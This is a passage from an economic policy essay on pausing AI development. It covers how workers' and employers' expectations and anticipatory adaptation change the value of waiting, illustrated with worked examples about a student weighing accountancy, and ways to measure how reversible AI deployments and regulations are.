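A pause in AI development would stop new capabilities from arriving, but firms and students would still act on what they expected to happen afterwards. The models by Gans and by Koh and Sanguanmoo omit these expectations. In both, harm depends on how widely people use a technology, not on how widely they expect to use it.

In the worked example, suppose that people prepare for the AI system while the government waits, and that rebuilding what they gave up costs an amount a if the system proves harmful. Waiting is then worth 50 − a/2. If a is 40, waiting is worth only 30, even though nobody has adopted the system.

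If people would prepare just as much after immediate adoption, a also adds to the loss from undoing it. Both options then lose a/2, so adopting is still better only if the other losses from undoing it are below 20. Anticipatory adaptation changes the choice only if one option encourages more of it. A deployment might convince more employers that AI will soon replace their staff, but it might also show them that the system is worse than they expected, as Klarna found with its chatbot. Employers would have less chance to learn this during a pause.

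A government can try to reduce a whichever option it chooses. If it spent 8 to keep training places open while waiting, and this lowered a from 40 to 10, waiting would be worth 37 instead of 30.

Announcing a pause would probably postpone people's expectations for AI more than lower them. In a stall, people can see that developers are trying to improve AI and failing, whereas a pause shows only that developers have chosen or been forced to wait. If the stated reason for the pause is that AI is becoming dangerously capable, some people might even raise their expectations.

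Suppose a student thinks accountancy would pay her £10,000 a year more than her next-best career until AI takes over the work, and £3,000 a year less for the rest of a 30-year career. If she expects AI to take over after five years, choosing accountancy would cost her £25,000, ignoring interest. A one-year pause in AI progress would reduce the loss to £12,000, so she would still avoid the profession. A two-year pause would turn the loss into a gain of £1,000, but only if she expects progress to resume at its old pace. Carlsmith warns that progress could build up during a pause and then reach a society that has not adapted to it. If she expects developers to catch up like this, even a two-year pause may not change her mind.

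A permanent speed limit could affect her more than a one-year pause, because it delays distant capabilities more than near ones. If the takeover is ten generations of AI away, a permanent 90-day wait per generation postpones it from five years to seven and a half, and she would then be £7,500 better off with accountancy. With a 14-day wait, she would still lose about £20,000. She would also have to believe that the limit would last for years, which is easier if the regulator has no reason to abandon it.

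Employers who plan only a few months ahead may respond to a short pause. A manager who was keeping ten support jobs vacant until the next model arrived might fill them if that model was now a year away. But a firm that needs five years to train an accountant would have little reason to change its plans. Employers could also still use existing AI to replace more staff during a pause, although the queue for retraining could shorten if new systems arrived more slowly.

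There is very little evidence on how people react to announced delays. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the day the company announced its 14-day wait and training delay. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. Investors do not seem to have considered the delay a serious threat to Anthropic's profits. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and it does not show what investors, let alone students, expected AI to be able to do.

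Researchers could measure this better by surveying the same employers and students before and after a pause was announced, asking when they expected AI to do a particular job and what they planned to do about it. The pause would only have postponed expectations if the expected dates moved back by its length, but it would have lowered them if many more people thought AI would not do the job during their careers.

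### Measuring reversibility

Before calling a deployment reversible, a strategist would need to know what it would cost to restore the earlier service and who would pay. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) distinguishes cheap, reversible "patches", such as changes to a model's price or speed, from "pivots" to a new underlying model, which cost more and are harder to reverse. Buhai proposes studying both through developers' release notes, published evaluations and other material. These records might show how easily a developer can reverse its decisions, but not what a reversal would cost customers who had dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

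A drill would reveal more of that cost. A group of hospitals could switch off an AI system for a week in randomly chosen departments, with safeguards for patients, and compare their delays, errors and overtime with those of other departments. Repeating the drill every year would show whether c was rising. The hospitals would also need to track training places, applications, and how many experienced staff could still work without AI, because a drill that experienced staff handle well would not reveal a shortage of people trained to replace them. If training places had fallen just as much in regions that never deployed the system, withdrawing it would probably not bring them back.

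Measuring how much people could learn by waiting is harder. Researchers could list the harms discovered after earlier AI systems were released and check how many of those harms laboratory tests had found, or could have found, beforehand. If most appeared only in use, delay alone would teach little about similar harms. The time from release to discovery would also show how much time c had to grow before anyone knew there was something to correct.

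To judge how reversible a rule is, a strategist would need to know who could repeal it, who would lose from repeal, how much of their compliance spending companies could recover, and whether repeal would undo the rule's effects. For example, a parliament could quickly lift a ban on AI tutoring, but the companies that had made the software might have closed. The same checks apply to a decision not to regulate, since companies and workers adapt to that too.
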